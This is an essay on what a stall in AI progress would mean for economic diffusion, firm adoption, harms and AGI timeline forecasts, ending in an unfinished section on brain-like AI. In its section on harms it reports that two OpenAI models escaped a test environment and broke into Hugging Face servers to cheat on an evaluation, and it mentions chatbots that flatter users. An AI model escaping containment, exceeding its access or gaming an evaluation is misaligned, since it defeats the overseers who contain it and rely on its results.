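Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in 2024 against declaring model scaling dead. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why powerful technologies spread slowly. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

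They distinguish four things that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, sometimes only after firms, customs and laws have changed. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example: training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use it is diffusion.

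Safety concerns slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, including predictions of criminal risk and insurance risk. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Institutions have reason to be careful. A tool from the health-records company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors were already making.

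Organisations also have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Many people can adopt a new technology and still use it very little. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the point in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that almost a year after OpenAI made reasoning models available to a vast number of people through ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

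Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say explicitly that they don't expect progress to end there. They think the economic effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument also implies that a stall might go almost unnoticed outside the AI industry for years, because many firms in 2030 would still be learning to use the models of 2026.

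That implication depends on the claim that the main obstacles lie outside the models. But some of the obstacles they describe are faults in the models, such as agents that can do a task but not reliably enough to be trusted with it. A model that has stopped improving won't become more reliable with time, even if managers reorganise an office around it.

### Whether existing methods could automate office work

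Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a much bolder claim on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. Bricken said we should expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress totally stalled. He thought companies could easily collect data on each kind of office task, and that the work was valuable enough to make this pay even if they had to train the model on every task individually.

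Douglas added that the current algorithms would be sufficient "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". When Patel asked what data he meant, Douglas said reinforcement learning would be much easier if developers could first pretrain on "every screen in America". They could then train the model on results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it.

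The claim is therefore that algorithms stop improving, not that models do. A model that had learned hundreds of office jobs this way would be far more capable than the one it replaced, and most people would call that progress.

Developers have a strong financial case for automating common tasks. Suppose a million people do similar bookkeeping for $60,000 a year each. A developer could spend $1 billion on data and training, automate only 5% of their work, and still save employers up to $3 billion a year. But if only 20 people at the same salary do a job in a way peculiar to their firm, their wages total $1.2 million a year, so nobody will pay for a large training set that covers only them.

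Patel (2025) based his reply on this kind of local knowledge. He thinks big companies are slow to use AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of a language model, not because their managers are stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, which are all short tasks that involve only language. He rated their work five out of ten.

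Patel thinks the fundamental problem was that the models weren't getting better at the job. His human editors had become very good by noticing their own mistakes and working out what he and his audience liked. A model can pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. It lacks continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training.

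Users can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Automatic summaries of earlier sessions also lose what was learned. He found that a coding agent would undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary omitted the reason for it. He guessed that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even if developers collected more data.

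The 25% figure is a guess based largely on editorial work, where taste matters more than in processing invoices. It is also an upper limit, and job losses near it would be a severe shock. Patel accepts that AI would automate many individual tasks but doubts that a firm could do without the people who do them.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting below Patel's essay, agreed that massive automation was unlikely without further progress but disagreed about why. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but he regarded these as differences of degree. He thought that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training for a particular use) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that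 developers just hadn't made this into an easy-to-use product. In software engineering, he thought models mostly failed for other reasons, such as getting confused.

Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then, developers were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. Patel thinks this shows that models can't learn such skills by themselves on the job, as people do. Bricken had proposed something very similar to these environments. If algorithms stalled, building them would become the main way to automate more work, and their cost would determine how many occupations were worth automating.

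Agents have improved since Patel made his guess, so a freeze now would start from a higher level than the one he considered. Their success rate on a set of real-world computer tasks has risen from 12% to about 66%, according to Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Still, if a job consisted of three such tasks and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, an unsupervised agent would complete all three only 29% of the time.

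Patel expects AI to change the economy slowly at first, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but they would expect different outcomes if models stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor see organisations as the main obstacle to adoption, which implies that firms would keep finding new uses for the same models for decades. Patel thinks the main obstacle is the models themselves, so he would expect adoption to level off once firms had automated the tasks that don't require experience of a particular workplace.

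### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method for estimating the size of the effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in the whole economy's productivity is roughly

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

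where each task counts in proportion to its economic value.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. He assumed that 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years, which gives 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he took an average cut in labour costs of 27% from early experiments. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or about 14.4%. The result is

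0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

The method treats the list of tasks that AI can do as fixed. That assumption is right for a world where AI stops improving, though critics can fairly object to it in a forecast where AI keeps improving. Which numbers to use for the systems of 2026 is still an open question.

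Newer measurements of the saving change little. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) lists productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. Gains reached 72% in marketing teams but were weak or negative on tasks requiring more judgment. A worker who produces 26% more per hour needs about 21% less time per unit of work, which is below Acemoglu's 27%. Many such studies tested older models, so today's saving could be higher.

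The share of tasks makes a bigger difference. Acemoglu's inputs predate agents that can work for hours and most of the fall in prices. The first row of the table is his calculation, and the second uses the 21% saving. The 40% and 50% figures in the other rows are illustrative assumptions.

| Tasks AI can affect | Share of those worth automating | Cut in labour cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
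|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 23% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% |

The estimate in the last row is eight times the one in the first, although no single input has much more than doubled. At that level, AI would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is a lot for a rich country. Patel's objection applies mainly to the cut in labour cost, because a firm saves little if it automates some of an editor's tasks but still has to employ the editor. Douglas and Bricken would put much higher figures in every column for office work.

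The formula also leaves out what AI newly makes possible, such as new products or faster scientific research, and the value people get from free chatbots. The economics chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is a little over half a percent of the country's annual output, and official statistics leave out most of it.

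### What firms had gained by 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms of all sizes whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months while the question stayed the same, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half.

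Other surveys give much higher numbers. According to the AI Index, as quoted in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Most American firms are small, whereas international business surveys tend to sample larger ones, and a big company counts as using AI if any part of it does. In almost every department, the Index found that fewer than 10% of organisations used AI agents.

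Working hours are a better measure. The National cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimating that generative AI was used in 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted productivity estimates for 2024 that assume AI makes an hour's work about 25% more productive. If that still held, using AI for 5.7% of hours would raise labour productivity by about 1.4%.

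Economists haven't found a gain of that size in national data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) used data up to about June for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, and conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small. They think the recent rise in American productivity probably reflects causes that came before generative AI spread. But they find that the companies selling AI models have grown fast enough to make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

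McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of businesses that the consulting firm published in August, also suggests that agents do not raise profits quickly. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are companies' own judgements, and a manager may not be able to tell how much of a year's profit came from AI. Even so, if agents raised profits quickly, the share of firms reporting an effect should have started to rise too.

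In programming, researchers can measure what comes out at the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). As with Naam's parallel agents, the steps that AI doesn't speed up may set the limit. If coding takes 36% of the time behind a release, and developers do it 2.8 times as fast, they will produce releases

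1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

times as fast. That matches the result, though 180% was the top of the range, and some of the extra code may simply have been longer or never meant for release.

AI hasn't removed the need for review. When METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed automated tests, they would have rejected about half, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). In an earlier METR trial, which The National also describes, experienced developers working on code they knew very well took 19% longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. The National blames organisational bottlenecks, but the trial fits Patel's explanation better, because the developers knew things about their projects that the AI didn't and weren't waiting for a manager to redesign their jobs.

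Stanford's AI100 panel wrote in its November 2026 report that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found no sign of economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

A believer in slow diffusion would expect this, since the returns on electricity took decades to appear, so the theory is hard to test until more time has passed. Firms that have already reorganised around AI offer an earlier test. If organisation is the real bottleneck, they should be outperforming other firms. The National reports that, in OpenAI's research on its business customers, the heaviest users see much larger benefits. But those benefits are self-reported, OpenAI sells the product, and people whose work suits AI will use it more.

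### How a frozen model can still become more useful

If developers stopped training models today, the systems built on existing models would still improve for some time, because what a model can do depends a good deal on the system around it.

Engineers could connect today's AI to a firm's records, give it better tools, have it save notes between sessions, and let it attempt each task several times. If each attempt succeeded independently half the time, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice the gain is smaller. METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at a third of two-hour tasks, so more retries would not have raised its success rate much above two thirds. The system also needs a reliable way to recognise a successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests but hard for a legal brief.

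Product design can lead people to use AI abilities they already have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, credit GPT-5's automatic switching between models with a dramatic increase in the use of reasoning models, which most people had never selected. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides, and this kind of work doesn't depend on models improving.

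If a stall affected only algorithms, developers could also fine-tune models for particular occupations. They would probably start with the largest occupations, for the same reasons that Bricken's argument is strongest there. Small firms would have to wait for the kind of easy-to-use product Greenblatt had in mind.

Falling prices also make more tasks worth automating. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. If an insurer used 500,000 tokens to check a claim several times against a long policy, the cost per claim would have fallen from $10 to 3.5 cents. The insurer might check only large claims at the 2022 price but could check all of them at the 2024 price. In Acemoglu's formula, this raises the share of tasks worth automating even if the best model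 does not improve.

Prices would probably fall more slowly after a complete stop. Part of the earlier fall came from developers training smaller models to match larger ones, which would end if all training stopped. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would still lower prices. If Patel is right, though, none of these improvements would give an AI system the knowledge an employee gains in six months on the job, so the system would remain a collection of well-equipped tools.

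### Harms that spread with use

Many of the harms AI causes today do not depend on better models. If an AI system does damage at a fixed rate per use, tripling its use triples the damage, unless people learn to prevent it. Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a year, according to Qazinform, though some of the increase may be due to closer attention.

Fraud is a clear case because cloned voices can already deceive people. The FBI counted almost $21 billion in American losses from internet crime in 2025, up 26%, and the AI100 panel attributes much of the increase to AI, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The whole increase was about $4.3 billion, which is a rough upper limit on what AI added that year. Fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025. If AI stopped improving, defenders such as banks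 could adopt procedures against cloned voices without worrying that next year's fakes would defeat them, but this would do little to help people whose faces appear in fake images.

Competition might also worsen the harms caused by chatbots that flatter their users. In an experiment published in *Science*, people who talked to an AI designed to agree with them became less willing to resolve conflicts and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred its answers. If rival chatbots were equally capable, flattery would be one of the few ways left to win customers.

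Delegating tasks to AI can also make people less honest. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, the proportion of people who acted honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12% when they could hand a task to an AI and give it a general goal, such as making more money. Because the change is in people's behaviour, it could spread through offices as agents do, even if the agents never improved.

Today's agents can also do serious damage. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Infobae notes that nobody had told them to do this. If AI stopped improving, companies would still have models that can do this, but engineers would have more time to learn how to contain them.

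Governments couldn't rely on a fixed list of dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that AI companions and the mental-health harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. The AI100 panel is less reassuring, saying that people have already used fake videos to influence elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can foresee AI's social effects three to five years ahead, even if only current capabilities spread. They therefore favour resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen harms.

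AI may harm young workers in ways that take decades to appear. By June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people their age in less exposed jobs. The evidence that AI caused this is mixed. An Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in those occupations but no rise in unemployment, and researchers in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours. Infobae's writer worries that if AI does the work beginners used to learn from, companies will run short of good judgement when their experienced staff retire. If AI did not improve, no better model would fill that gap, so firms would have to keep training beginners even though AI could do their work more cheaply.

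## How a slowdown changes forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Many forecasters expect AI to keep improving but doubt that its present pace can last, because developers are adding computing power, money and researchers much faster than the world can go on supplying them. If they are right, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, will probably arrive either within a few years or much later.

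### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year and that better algorithms were worth the same again. Together they would raise "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, about tenfold a year. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" if that trend continued. His heading for what happens otherwise, "It's this decade or bust", appears in *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of course slides from Rose-Hulman.

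Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so each further tenfold increase has some chance of being enough. The chance that AGI arrives in any one year therefore depends on how much effective compute grows that year. That growth is unusually fast now, for reasons that can't last. Spending on the largest training runs has been growing as a share of the economy, but once a run costs around a trillion dollars, spending can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers have made one-off gains by specialising hardware for AI and using less precise arithmetic. The number of researchers can't keep multiplying once the field employs a large share of the world's best technical people. When these sources of growth run out, each tenfold increase takes longer and the yearly chance of arrival falls.

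Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten steps, and that developers complete one step a year for four years, then one every four years. If AGI has not arrived by the start of a given year, its chance of arriving that year is 10% in the first year, 14% in the fourth and only 4% in the fifth.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | If growth never slows | If growth slows after four years |
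|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 8 years |
| 75% | 7.5 years | 18 years |

The slowdown leaves the early dates alone and stretches the late ones.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a later version of the argument, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Progress comparable to that of the first six or so years after ChatGPT's launch would then take 20 to 25 years. Natural text for training would run out at about the time compute growth slowed, and training in reasoning might mostly draw out abilities that the pretrained model already had.

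### Why growth might not slow so much

Effective compute depends on algorithms as well as compute. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that even if AI's share of the economy stops rising, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they would increase it 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If the slowdown in the ten-step example were only that severe, the median wait would be 5.6 years instead of 8, and the "bust" would mostly disappear.

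This objection holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. Hardware may also improve more slowly, since chipmakers fund research from their sales and would have less to spend if sales levelled off.

The same post points out that researchers have twice found a new way to scale when an old one ran into trouble, and could do so again. Nobody can plan when such a discovery will come, but the possibility of one keeps the chance of AGI arriving in any given year above some minimum. A discovery might even lead to AGI through a different kind of AI.

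AI could also do the research itself, which would remove the limit on the supply of researchers. In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for month-long horizons. METR's study of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance, which suggests that the prediction was about right. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Any acceleration that came from extra spending will fade when spending levels off, but acceleration from AI's own work could sustain progress during the slowdown.

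### From sixteen hours to a working month

The time horizon gives a more concrete way to see what a slowdown does. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon needs

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

to reach it. The wait is that number multiplied by the doubling time. The table counts from May 2026, when METR published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview. Its last column starts from 16 minutes, for reasons given below.

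| Doubling time | Wait from 16 hours | Date reached | Wait from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13.5 months | Mid-2027 | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 3.4 years | Autumn 2029 | 9.3 years |
| 24 months | 6.8 years | Early 2033 | 18.6 years |
| Full stall | Never | Never | Never |

In a similar calculation in 2025, METR's researchers started from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days. They projected that reaching a month-long horizon would take eight doublings, or about 4.8 years. At that rate, growth from 39 minutes to 16 hours should have taken 33 months, but it took about 17. The researchers warned that such forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling rate than to errors in the starting level.

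Errors in the starting level matter more in a slowdown than when doublings come quickly. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the wait is one doubling longer, which means four months on the fast trend but two years on the slowest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, in OpenAI's own research, AI completes 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. If that measure is right and the horizon doubles every two years, AI would not reliably do a month's research work until the mid-2040s.

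Even then, a month-long horizon would not be AGI, because horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks with cheap, easy checks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. For a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks, that implies about 320 hours, or nearly two working months, on the easily checked tasks and only five to eight hours on the random ones. By this estimate, AI already has a horizon of more than a month on easily checked software tasks, but it still can't do most people's jobs.

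METR's researchers write that AGI would have an "infinite" horizon, meaning that it could complete tasks of any length that people can. If so, no number of doublings reaches it, and either the trend must eventually bend upwards or the measure must stop being useful. Forecasters have to guess where the useful threshold lies, and they revise their guesses. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by more than three years if it doubles every two years.

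### What slower compute would do to the trend

The doubling times in the table are assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived one from planned spending instead. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve as developers put more compute into experiments, though ideas may get harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

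growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and r how strongly algorithmic progress responds to growth in experimental compute. The study uses values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for r, which multiply out to about 0.89. Ten times the compute therefore gives a horizon nearly eight times as long, and almost half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from algorithms that the extra compute helped to discover. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the horizon halves too. This is a direct answer to the objection that algorithms would carry on regardless, if the model is right.

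Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with nearly the same algorithms throughout. The model predicts a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for language models with an inefficient mix of size and data. However, the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to tail off at the top.

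The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under those projections, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. When the researchers let the returns to compute decline, as their test hinted they might, the delay to even a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

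The study's starting assumption is out of date. It uses the old seven-month doubling time, at which GPT-5's restated horizon of 214 minutes would have reached 16 hours around November 2026. METR reported a model at that level half a year earlier. At a four-month doubling time, a one-month horizon arrives in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins, and the delay nearly disappears. Slower compute would then affect only progress beyond a one-month horizon.

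The model also assumes that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips, cannot happen. An appendix adds human researchers to the model and finds that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But it counts only OpenAI's staff, which was growing 1.6-fold a year. By the appendix's estimates, research labour that grew tenfold a year would be enough to double the horizon annually without any growth in compute. The forecast therefore again depends mainly on whether AI agents amount to labour of that kind.

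### Ord's expectation of slowing from 2027

In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, from February 2026, Toby Ord described his predictions of a slowdown as "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought some gains from larger pretraining runs were still to come and that a large batch of new chips was about to arrive. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his predictions.

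Ord's forecast may be hard to check even in 2027. He thought METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, and his main objection to inference scaling is its rapidly rising cost. A benchmark that ignores cost would barely reflect that problem. Better tests would be the cost of completing a task of a given length, or progress on work that a computer can't check. In a July interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gave the example of running a café. An AI that learned to do this by trial and error, as models learn mathematics, might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

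Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that at least doubles the pace of science. Chips aside, he also sees reason for the yearly chance of its arrival to fall if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, because that failure will be evidence that current methods can't do it.

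### Where forecasters stood in 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, moved its forecasts furthest. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward only slightly.

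Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their minds because of METR's study of Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. They estimated that the use of AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They wrote the post in a hurry and relied heavily on a report whose strongest evidence outsiders can't see. But one of their simplest methods, which extends recent progress in a straight line with no further acceleration, still gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in its inputs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance for 2027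 somewhat below 50%.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The 2050 date leaves out futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. When those are included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

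These experts' answers imply a yearly chance of under 2% until 2039 and a little under 3% from then until 2065. With no early peak, the answers do not seem to reflect a belief in "soon or much later". The experts do seem to expect a slowdown. Their median forecasts had the 80% horizon growing from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of 2026, doubling every seven months, but not reaching eight hours until 2030. After 2026, that implies a doubling time of at least two and a half years, slower than any in the table above. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

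On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the forecast dates in late July were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The four-year gap comes purely from the questions' different definitions of general AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
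| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Ord, July | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI by a demanding definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a conditional forecast, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, to know what happens if it does nothing. A school system needs an unconditional forecast, which includes the chance of a slowdown. If AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by a given date without a deliberate slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the school system should plan on a 42% chance (70% of 60%).

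### What a median date hides

Brendan Halstead's personal forecast in the AI Futures Project's August update gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. By this forecast, if it hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is roughly 24% until 2030 and 13% in the five years after. The AI Futures Project said its model has a long tail of late dates partly because growth in compute and human labour slows in later years.

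Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay Ord wrote earlier in 2026, shows that a single date leaves out how uncertain a forecast is. At that time, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2030. His full forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival before the American presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. A ministry that planned only for 2030 would not be preparing for the earliest or latest of these periods, which together have a 52% chance.

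The median can also jump while the chance of a long wait changes much less. In the ten-step example, a fifth year of fast growth moves the median from eight years to five but lowers the chance of waiting more than 15 years only from about a third to a quarter. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Even so, he and his colleagues put a 35% to 65% chance on AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028, leaving a similar chance that it comes later.

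## A language-model plateau followed by a different kind of AI

If language models level off and researchers then find another way to build human-level AI, the plateau would only delay its arrival. Safety researchers have developed most of their current methods on language models, and some of those methods might not work on the new systems.

Several well-known researchers expect a new basic way of building AI. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, with another age of research beginning in 2026. The interview itself, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, also covers why people generalise better than models. Sutskever had earlier said that if language models proved less valuable than hoped, the most likely reason would be poor reliability, though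 he thought that outcome unlikely. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes him comparing language models to his self-driving Tesla, which seems to do everything but still has a long way to go on reliability.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks the first AGI may come from another branch of deep learning.

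### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, developed this scenario in two essays in June 2025. *Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why he expects a new kind of AI to arrive suddenly, probably in 5 to 25 years. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better and faster than people in essentially every field.) *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why he thinks such AI would be harder to align, meaning harder to give the goals its developers intend.

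Byrnes believes language models will never carry out large projects unaided, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He says he won't argue for this in the essay, but he does give a reason to expect a limit. In his view, language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no obvious way to go beyond what people already know. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof that no person has ever written. Models have kept improving since the essay appeared, though a time horizon of 16 hours is still far short of the years it takes to build a company.

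Byrnes bases his case for a different system on the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which contains about 100 million repeating units. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. Although the brain proves that some algorithm can do these things, researchers may not find it soon, and decades of well-funded work have not found it so far.

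Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would provide about enough computing power to train such a system from scratch, and that the training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running roughly 10^15 operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks at full speed. A commenter estimated a human lifetime's computation at about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost roughly $200,000 at the time. At the same price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

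These numbers depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. If the numbers are roughly right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

### How sudden the rise could be

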